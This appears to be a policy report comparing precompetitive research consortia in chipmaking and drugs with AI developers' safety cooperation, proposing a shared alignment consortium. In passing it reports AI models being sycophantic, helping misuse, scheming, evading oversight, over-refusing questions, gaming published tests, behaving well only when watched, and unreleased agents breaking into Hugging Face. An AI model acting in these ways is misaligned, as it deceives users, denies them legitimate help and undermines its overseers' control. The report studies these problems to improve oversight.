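Protein structures had been one of the clearest examples of precompetitive research until Google DeepMind learned to predict them with AI. Its AlphaFold 3 model, released in 2024, can also predict how a protein and a possible drug fit together. Such models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, where the SGC deposits its structures, so publicly shared research helped produce a model that drug companies could not freely use.

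DeepMind at first withheld AlphaFold 3's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, but now lets scientists download them for some non-commercial purposes. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said the company had to balance access for scientists against the commercial interests of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same owner (Understanding AI, *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*). AlphaFold 3's public server was still closed to commercial users in June 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*).

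Drug companies reacted much as Merck had in 1994, by helping to pay for a public alternative. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University had co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to reproduce DeepMind's models openly, and he needed millions of dollars' worth of computing power. OpenFold gives the companies that support it early access to its models and some influence over its research, then releases the finished models, code and training data to everyone.

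By March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium had released all of these for OpenFold3, its version of AlphaFold 3. It claimed similar accuracy on most kinds of prediction but admitted that antibodies remained difficult. Isomorphic Labs had meanwhile built a newer private system. In a report described by Scientific American, the company claims that this system predicts the strength of drug binding more accurately than Boltz-2, a leading open model. If so, OpenFold has freed companies from relying on AlphaFold 3 without giving them the best technology available.

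### Training a shared model on private structures

Drug companies have thousands of unpublished structures from their own research that OpenFold lacks. Of more than 240,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris is a Berlin company that runs joint training for a network of nine drug companies. Five of them (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) used 20,167 private structures to improve OpenFold3.

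They used federated learning, as the MELLODDY companies had, so no structure left its owner's computers. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that they still had to agree on a common data format, quality standards and a way to set aside test structures without showing them to one another. The training then took about a month. The table shows results from Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* for 1,056 private structures the model was not trained on.

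| Measure | OpenFold3 before | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality prediction of where protein and molecule meet | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Correct position of the molecule | 28.9% | 46.8% |

The new model was 10 to 11 percentage points ahead of the best public model tested. It also beat every version that a company had trained on its own data alone, the comparison that matters most to a company deciding whether to take part. But the test structures came from the same five companies as the training data, so the model may do less well on other companies' molecules. The work has not been peer reviewed and outside researchers cannot freely test the model, as the Russian business magazine Инк points out.

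The participating companies own the new model's weights. In 2025 they had no plans to offer the model to non-members, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*. The industry therefore draws two boundaries for the same technology, because the general model is open to everyone but the version trained on company data is open only to the companies that supplied it.

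Two projects announced in September 2026 go further towards finished drugs. In the first, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model to predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins. According to Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*, their data include many molecules that failed to bind, results that companies rarely publish. Chemists could use the model to choose between versions of a drug they are already developing. The final models should be ready in early 2027.

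The second project predicts whether an antibody drug will be practical to manufacture. AbbVie, argenx, Lundbeck and Takeda founded it, according to Tech.eu's *Berlin’s Apheris and Ginkgo bring pharma giants together to train AI* (2026). They will contribute some of their own antibody sequences. Ginkgo Datapoints, a testing company, will add public sequences to bring the total to 10,000 and measure them all in the same way. Each company can train models on the full set without seeing the others' sequences. Neither project has produced results yet.

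### What moves the boundary

The best guide to where companies stop sharing is how close the research is to revenue. This explains why they paid for public gene data but not for Arch2POCM, and why they share even drug candidates for tuberculosis, which earns them little. It does not explain the two new projects, which use data from work on drugs the companies hope to sell. Companies can use their data in these projects because federated learning keeps each company's data private.

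Companies often begin sharing in response to an outside threat. Japanese competition brought American chipmakers together, gene patents prompted the Merck Gene Index, and DeepMind's restrictions brought drug companies to OpenFold. But SmithKline Beecham responded to gene patents with an exclusive deal, and companies supported ADNI because of a shared difficulty in measuring Alzheimer's rather than an outside threat.

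A strong supplier can lead rivals to collaborate less or more. SEMATECH's members worked together to help weak toolmakers, and had less need to once ASML could develop the most important machine itself. DeepMind was also far ahead in its field, but drug companies responded by funding a competitor to its model. ASML sells machines to rival chipmakers and does not make chips, whereas DeepMind has a sister company that aims to discover drugs. Rivals can leave research to a strong supplier if it will sell to all of them and does not compete with them.

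High costs are a common reason for companies to share research. William Spencer told the Institute of Medicine that a new chip factory cost about $1 billion by 1985, so building the wrong one was ruinous and building none meant losing customers. Cost also helps to explain the joint work on extreme ultraviolet light. But Arch2POCM failed even though clinical trials are expensive too, and the Merck Gene Index began with only $10 million.

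In chipmaking, rising costs eventually had the opposite effect by driving most companies out of the most advanced production. The number of rivals explains the end of the roadmap well, since four companies could deal with suppliers directly in a way that 19 could not. But it does not explain why drug companies pool data in groups of only four or five, and companies with few rivals sometimes still share costs, as the joint investment in ASML showed.

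These forces usually act together, so a handful of cases cannot show which is strongest. SEMATECH's founders, for example, faced high costs, weak suppliers and Japanese competition at once. But the cases do suggest why the two industries matured differently. A chipmaker can lose its place among the leaders by falling one generation behind, and few have kept up. Many large drug companies remain because each can survive for years on a few patented medicines, and they still have tools they would rather pay for together.

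## What AI developers already share on safety

Frontier developers warn one another about security flaws and help fund outside research. They do little joint research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. The closest they have come was in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. No frontier developers are known to run a joint alignment laboratory.

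| Arrangement | Type | What companies contribute | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Exchange of information | Warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The other members |
| AI Safety Fund | Funding | Money | Independent researchers |
| Alignment Project | Funding | Money and computing power | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests | Small-scale joint research | Access to models, and staff time | Each other, then the public |
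| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Standard setting | Not yet settled | Developers and auditors |

### Warnings between rivals

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta are now members too, according to June 2026 testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). He does not list Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as a member.

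In March 2025 every member signed an agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control

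Sharing is voluntary, and at first only members could take part. The Forum had already tried simpler approaches, such as helping to notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

Companies lose little by sharing information about jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a company can describe it without revealing how it trained its own model. SEMATECH's members likewise shared work on chipmaking machines but not their manufacturing recipes.

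The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on questions about biology or computer security whose answers could help either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum says this has made members' models safer. But it does not say how many warnings members have exchanged, or describe a flaw that a company fixed because of one, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has helped.

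The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside it, starting with other frontier developers. In a May 2026 brief, it also called for clearer legal protection for companies that share information, including with governments (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

The agreement mainly concerns people who misuse or attack AI models. It touches on alignment where it mentions models acting autonomously, but a new method of training a model not to deceive its users would not clearly fit any of its three categories. Such a method is closer to a manufacturing recipe, because it might also make a model more useful to customers.

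The Forum also sets some standards. In late 2026 it was inviting comments on a common way to rate jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A short piece of text that anyone could paste in to get working attack code would rate much higher than a trick that takes an expert days and produces little of practical use. With a common scale, companies can agree on which flaws to fix first. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores.

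### Paying for outside research

The Frontier Model Forum's founding companies and four philanthropic donors started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund makes grants to researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* says the fund's main purpose was to develop ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

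It has made two rounds of grants. The first began in April 2024, and in December 2025 the Forum announced more recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. One grant helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Another supported a similar test for bacteria. Like ADNI's measures of Alzheimer's disease, a good test can help every developer. But these tests measure what a model can do, not whether it will follow its developers' intentions.

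The founders chose the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, to run the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund itself since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum has a conflict of interest because it is the developers' own industry body and the fund pays people to evaluate those developers' models, although there is no evidence that it has turned down research its members would dislike. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

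The fund is small compared with the consortia described earlier. Two drug companies joining the SGC would together pay about the same amount, and SEMATECH spent nearly 20 times that amount each year from 1988 to 1992.

The Alignment Project is a larger fund that deals directly with alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud-computing business, charities, and public research funders in Britain and Canada. OpenAI and Microsoft had joined by February 2026, when the British government put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. At the same time, the government announced the first 60 grants, to teams in eight countries. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon also supplies computing power.

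Rival developers are therefore already paying for some of the same alignment research. But they are donors, and neither fund requires them to contribute their own unpublished research or lend their scientists. An outside team can study a published model or work on theory, but it may never learn that a developer has already tried its idea without success.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

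In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already available to customers. The companies used each other's models through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model, and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

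Anthropic looked for problems such as sycophancy (agreeing too readily with users), helping with harmful requests, and attempts to avoid human oversight. It found that o3 generally behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed their instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or schemed against their users. The models were good at following the order of priority but did worse on some jailbreak tests. In the tests for made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, which kept their errors down but made them less helpful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more mistakes.

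The exercise showed that two close rivals could look for alignment problems in each other's models and publish unflattering results without having to reveal how they trained their own. It did not settle whose models were safer, because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic have repeated the exercise. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on talks about a legally binding version. The companies' lawyers had been working to complete the agreement earlier in the year, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, but a person familiar with the talks did not know whether they had finished. Both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations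 as still under way.

Under the proposed terms, each company would again have API access to the other's commercially available models, and neither would keep the other's data. This would protect trade secrets, but the companies would find problems only after a model was on sale. The agreement would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In September 2026, Musk proposed that rival laboratories test one another's models before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has instead supported placing independent evaluators inside each company.

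OpenAI began doing this in November, when it signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
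- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI is training them.

Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the researchers who built them. OpenAI would be unlikely to give Anthropic any of this access. The assessors could in principle act as trusted intermediaries between developers, but these agreements are with OpenAI alone, and other developers will learn only what the assessors publish. Goodfire plans to publish its findings, though it is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

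### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He thought most of its funding would probably have to come from industry, because it would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on his idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

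Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It did not appear to have launched by early December.

Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four tasks for the planned authority: supporting outside organisations that test models before release, writing guidelines for reporting safety incidents, defining what developers' voluntary safety promises mean in practice, and setting qualifications for auditors. Agreed tests and incident reports could give researchers better data,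 but none of the four tasks is joint alignment research.

The working group has not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group think it has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

It is also unclear which companies the authority would cover. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The authority could apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough, but it would set that threshold itself. Some people in the industry fear this would let the largest companies put up barriers to competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American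 developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modeling their planned Standards Authority on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has explained how the new authority would enforce its rules. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and a federal agency supervises it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. Without similar legal backing, an AI company could leave the Standards Authority if it disliked a decision.

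The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but it did not get enough support within the administration. Officials told the companies to reach an industry consensus first.

The government has since promoted a looser arrangement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to oversee the monitoring, hire outside assessors and have a board committee review the results. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that they also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. It suggests that this clause might serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for, though the clause would not prevent private lawsuits.

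On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They may therefore choose their auditors before there is a Standards Authority to set auditors' qualifications.

Some companies outside this group have also promised to follow common standards. In November, ten AI companies and six countries backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which includes commitments to shared technical standards and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies, and says Google and Meta have not signed. Cohere's signature suggests that Gomez objects less to common standards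 than to letting three of his largest competitors write them.

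## What the cases suggest for a shared alignment research consortium

AI developers could share tests and research tools fairly easily, as chipmakers and drug companies have done. Sharing their training methods would be much harder. Much of alignment research concerns those methods, so a consortium that avoided them would be easier to run but less useful.

### What people have proposed

OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) recommended in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies create datasets for safety research together and agree on common benchmarks. They noted that companies did little joint research, partly because it was hard to separate research code and data from product plans. This obstacle has probably grown, because AI companies now have far more revenue to protect.

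Later proposals differ mainly in how much developers would share. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls on developers to publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests, but keep their capabilities work private. It argues that better alignment methods make a rival less likely to lose control of its AI, which makes everyone safer. The post is mainly about government AI projects and concedes that governments would not publish their methods unless a law required it.

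People trying to set up a charity for sharing alignment research have proposed a research hub with tiers of access. Frontier developers would contribute the most research and see the most in return. Universities and smaller companies would see less, and the public would get summaries. Contributors could keep a finding for their own use for 6 to 18 months before the hub shared it more widely.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a large joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and developers would agree to give it access to their models. Ho and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were unsure whether such a laboratory would be the best way to make AI safer.

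In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage goes much further than the two papers he helped write. He wants companies and countries to merge their most advanced AI work into one civilian project, which could take its time over safety because no competitor would be close behind. The members would begin with secure data centres and safety research, then build the most capable AI together. That last step goes beyond precompetitive research, since members would be sharing the product itself. Brundage says he is not sure this is the right plan.

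### Drawing the boundary

The table compares three things that developers could share.

| What developers share | Closest earlier case | What each developer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and research tools | ADNI's standard brain scans | Very little |
| Access to models | The European Lead Factory's tests on rivals' compounds | How its models behave |
| Training methods | SEMATECH's failed plan to share manufacturing processes | How it makes its product |

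Every developer needs to know whether a model will deceive its users, or behave well only when someone is watching. A common way to measure this would let developers compare alignment methods, much as drug companies use ADNI's measures to compare treatments. But a model trained on published test questions may learn to pass without behaving any better, a problem that brain scans avoid because they do not change the patient. The consortium would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

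Developers could also pool reports of what went wrong. An alliance of more than 100 organisations has proposed an exchange for findings about AI security incidents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Members would have fixed deadlines for reporting, such as 72 hours to tell affected customers.

Sharing models is riskier, but developers don't have to hand them over completely. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop many safety tests through an API. Researchers who study the computations inside a model need its weights, but may not need the newest model. TB Drug Accelerator members made a similar compromise when they pooled old antibiotics that nobody was developing.

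Training methods are the hardest to share. A consortium could avoid exposing anyone's secrets by developing methods on a smaller model of its own. But SEMATECH's members found they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, and a method that works on a small model may likewise fail on a much more capable one. Each developer would have to try the method on its own latest model and tell the others whether it worked.

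Imec's contracts for insulating materials offer a partial solution. AI developers could likewise share how a method works but keep their own results private. However, other developers would then not learn that the method had failed on a powerful model, which is the most useful warning. A consortium should at least require members to report failures, even if they withhold the details.

### Owning and releasing the results

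The SGC's rule of publishing everything without patents would suit tests, datasets and software for studying models. Universities and small developers could use them without negotiating a licence, and large developers would still compete on their models. The rule would work less well for findings that could help an attacker or reveal how a company trains its products.

Tiered contracts let members share some of this more sensitive work. But the proposed head start of 6 to 18 months is too long. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated, so other developers might receive a method only after they had trained and released the model that needed it. SEMATECH's one-year ban on sales to non-members hurt its own suppliers, and a long delay in sharing an alignment method could harm the public.

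Giving members a head start is easier to defend for commercial by-products. Ho and colleagues suggest that a joint laboratory publish its safety findings, and that its members jointly own other valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

A trusted intermediary could help with methods that developers are reluctant to reveal first. Askell and colleagues give a simple rule for when a company should cooperate. Let p be the chance that the other company also cooperates. Cooperation is worthwhile if

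p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the company's gain if both cooperate, b its gain if it cooperates alone, c its gain if only the other company does, and d its gain if neither does.

Suppose two developers each have an alignment method. Each gains 10 if they exchange methods, and 2 if both keep them secret. A developer that shares and gets nothing back loses 4, while one that receives a method without giving one gains 8. Sharing is better than secrecy only if a developer is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will share too.

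Now suppose an intermediary releases the methods only after receiving both. A developer that submits its method alone loses only the effort of preparing it, so its gain falls from 2 to 1. The other developer receives nothing new and gains 2. Submitting a method is now worthwhile if the other developer is more than about 11 per cent likely to submit one too.

This example uses invented numbers to show how an intermediary can let companies cooperate even when they hardly trust each other. The intermediary would also have to check the methods before exchanging them, since a developer could submit one that it knew didn't work.

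### Choosing the agenda and using the results

If developers choose all the research, they will probably favour work on faults that annoy customers, such as flattery and made-up facts. They have less reason to study problems that may appear only in much more capable systems. Companies similarly chose most of IMI's topics and left out some important diseases. But developers know more than outsiders about how their current models fail, so a consortium needs their advice.

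As a compromise, developers could choose half the projects, while public funders and independent scientists choose the other half. The consortium could also copy the Innovative Health Initiative's equal split of board votes between public and private members, though it would need a rule for breaking deadlocks.

The members would also need to agree on an agenda quickly. CSIS says SEMATECH took shape largely through planning workshops before and during its first year. AI developers could hold similar workshops to list the abilities they expect future models to have and the tests each ability would require. They would have to avoid discussing release dates, for both antitrust and commercial reasons.

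Results are useful only if the people training the next model adopt them. An alignment consortium could borrow researchers who would argue for its methods when they returned, as SEMATECH's engineers did. But loans of up to 30 months would be too long, because colleagues might replace the whole training system while a researcher was away.

Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, in which researchers work for both a developer and the joint laboratory. This would get results to developers faster, and would address their worry that a laboratory might take safety experts away from the companies that most need them. But someone who moves between the two every week can easily carry secrets in either direction. Loans of three to six months may be a better compromise, if developers send people influential enough to change how their companies train models. SEMATECH had to press its members to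 send their best engineers.

### An illustrative budget

The table applies SEMATECH's dues formula (1 per cent of sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year) to the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are recent revenues scaled up to a full year. The $70 billion used for OpenAI is based on Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. The $65 billion used for Anthropic is based on Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which gives a figure for the end of July. The calculation relies on uncertain press reports, and neither company has proposed these payments.

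| Rule | OpenAI ($ million a year) | Anthropic ($ million a year) | Total ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH's dues, with the $15 million maximum | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 per cent with no maximum | 700 | 650 | 1,350 |
| Flat 0.1 per cent | 70 | 65 | 135 |

The maximum makes SEMATECH's formula almost meaningless for companies of this size. Each would pay about 0.02 per cent of its revenue, whereas a chipmaker with $3 billion in sales paid 0.5 per cent. The minimum would be a problem for small developers, because a start-up with $10 million in revenue would pay $1 million, or a tenth of its revenue, compared with $10,000 at a flat 0.1 per cent.

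If one researcher and their computing power cost $1 million a year, the two companies' dues would pay for 30 researchers under SEMATECH's formula and 135 at the flat rate. SEMATECH had about 400 technical staff. Research on the largest models could cost much more per person, so even $135 million might not go far unless members also donated computing power. The consortium would then have to decide what that computing power was worth, as IMI had to with in-kind contributions. A developer that valued its computing power at the price it charges customers could claim to have given far more than it had spent.

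Setting fees for Google and Meta would be harder because they earn most of their money from products other than AI. They would have to agree on what counted as AI revenue, or pay a fixed fee.

Public money could cover the early years. IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the National Semiconductor Technology Center follow imec's example and rely on public money for five years, then more on participation fees for the next five. Natcast's closure shows the danger of depending on one government during that time. An alignment consortium would be safer if companies paid a substantial share from the start and several governments contributed the rest.

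### Where the analogy may fail

Alignment methods can improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models better behaved and more useful. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* acknowledges this and suggests leaving out details that would improve capabilities. It also claims that publishing alignment methods carries no strategic disadvantage, which cannot be true of a method that makes a rival's model more useful.

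The best reply is that precompetitive research often has commercial value. SEMATECH's members shared work on machines that made their factories more profitable, because they competed on the chips they made with those machines. Some alignment work is similar. A test for deception can help every developer without revealing how to train a better model. Developers would have more reason to keep a new training method private, so this reply supports a narrow consortium better than a broad one.

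In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that the locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Some alignment tools may be as easy to separate from the rest of a model, but reinforcement learning from human feedback is not.

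Some findings are dangerous to publish. A report on how a model escaped its safeguards could help someone remove them, and a test for biological weapons knowledge might contain that knowledge. The SGC's policy of publishing everything would therefore be reckless here. A consortium could instead publish a test's scores without its questions, and warn the affected developers about a flaw before describing it publicly. Bucknall and colleagues think that rival countries could most safely work together on safety protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI systems. Their conclusions may also apply to rival companies, though companies have less reason to fear that a partner will use their research in a weapon.

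Delay is a more serious problem. SEMATECH took about two years to find its role, and the SGC had barely started work four years after a drug company suggested it. An alignment consortium that took as long might be studying models that nobody used any more.

Developers can work together faster when a project is small, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a single summer. Some problems last through several generations of models, so slower research on them can still be useful. A consortium could therefore begin with a few projects of three to six months under a standard contract, and build a permanent laboratory only if those projects succeed. Negotiating the contract may take longer than the research, since lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic spent months discussing a binding agreement for further tests.

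AI developers also keep their most valuable secrets in code and model weights, not patents. A rule against patents, like the SGC's, would give other developers little they could use. A leak could do much more harm than a lost patent dispute, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Brundage suggests dividing knowledge among parts of a joint project so that no one person can leak all of it. But this would make collaboration harder.

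Like the MELLODDY drug companies, which never moved their data, AI developers could run a consortium's tests on their own computers and send back only the results. The consortium would need independent inspectors to check that the developers had run the tests properly. This arrangement would protect model weights well, but it would not help researchers who need to examine a model closely to understand why it misbehaves.

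The public would receive much of the benefit of alignment research, so companies may spend too little on it even when they work together. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $60 million to a consortium's members and $200 million to everyone else. The members would not fund it on their own. If governments pay half, the members spend $50 million for a benefit of $60 million, and the project can go ahead. The public benefit is therefore a reason for governments to subsidise a consortium.

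Developers might still use the consortium to cut their own safety teams, as SEMATECH's members probably cut their own research spending. According to Lawfare, Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, said on resigning in 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". A consortium that replaced internal safety work could lower the priority of safety further. Governments could require members to maintain their own alignment spending as a condition of public money, although companies might relabel other research to comply.

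Spillovers give some reason for optimism. Brundage notes that staff often move between AI companies, which makes secrets hard to keep. If most of the benefit of alignment research goes to rivals, then under the earlier model of joint research, developers would do more of it by planning together.

### Publication, grants and regulation

Developers could publish more of their alignment research without forming a consortium. Publishing needs no joint budget or board, and it reaches researchers whom a consortium might exclude. It is the better choice for a finished test or method that is safe to release and has little commercial value. But a developer has little reason to publish failed experiments, and publication does not let outside researchers examine a private model. A consortium could help with both if its members agreed to share more than they would otherwise publish.

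Public grants can support research that companies neglect, and let scientists criticise developers without depending on them for money. The Alignment Project already does some of this, so a separate consortium would be wasteful unless it also gave grant holders access to several developers' models and to engineers who know how those models work. Governments could start by requiring developers who take part in an existing fund to provide this access, which would be quicker than building a joint laboratory.

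Regulation can make a reluctant company use what researchers discover, which neither grants nor a consortium can do, and it also applies to companies that would never join a consortium. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that industry standards should "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) describes two American legislative efforts that OpenAI reportedly supported in September. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent assessors. Senators were also drafting a bill to let the commerce secretary have models tested before release.

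Such laws need tests that work, and companies could help develop them. Drug companies pooled trial data at the Critical Path Institute partly because regulators might accept the results, and AI developers might pool their evidence about alignment tests for the same reason. This is probably the strongest case for a consortium, because the research needs information from several rivals and every developer would use the results. A regulator would still need its own experts to check the tests, since the developers would have helped design the standard they had to meet.
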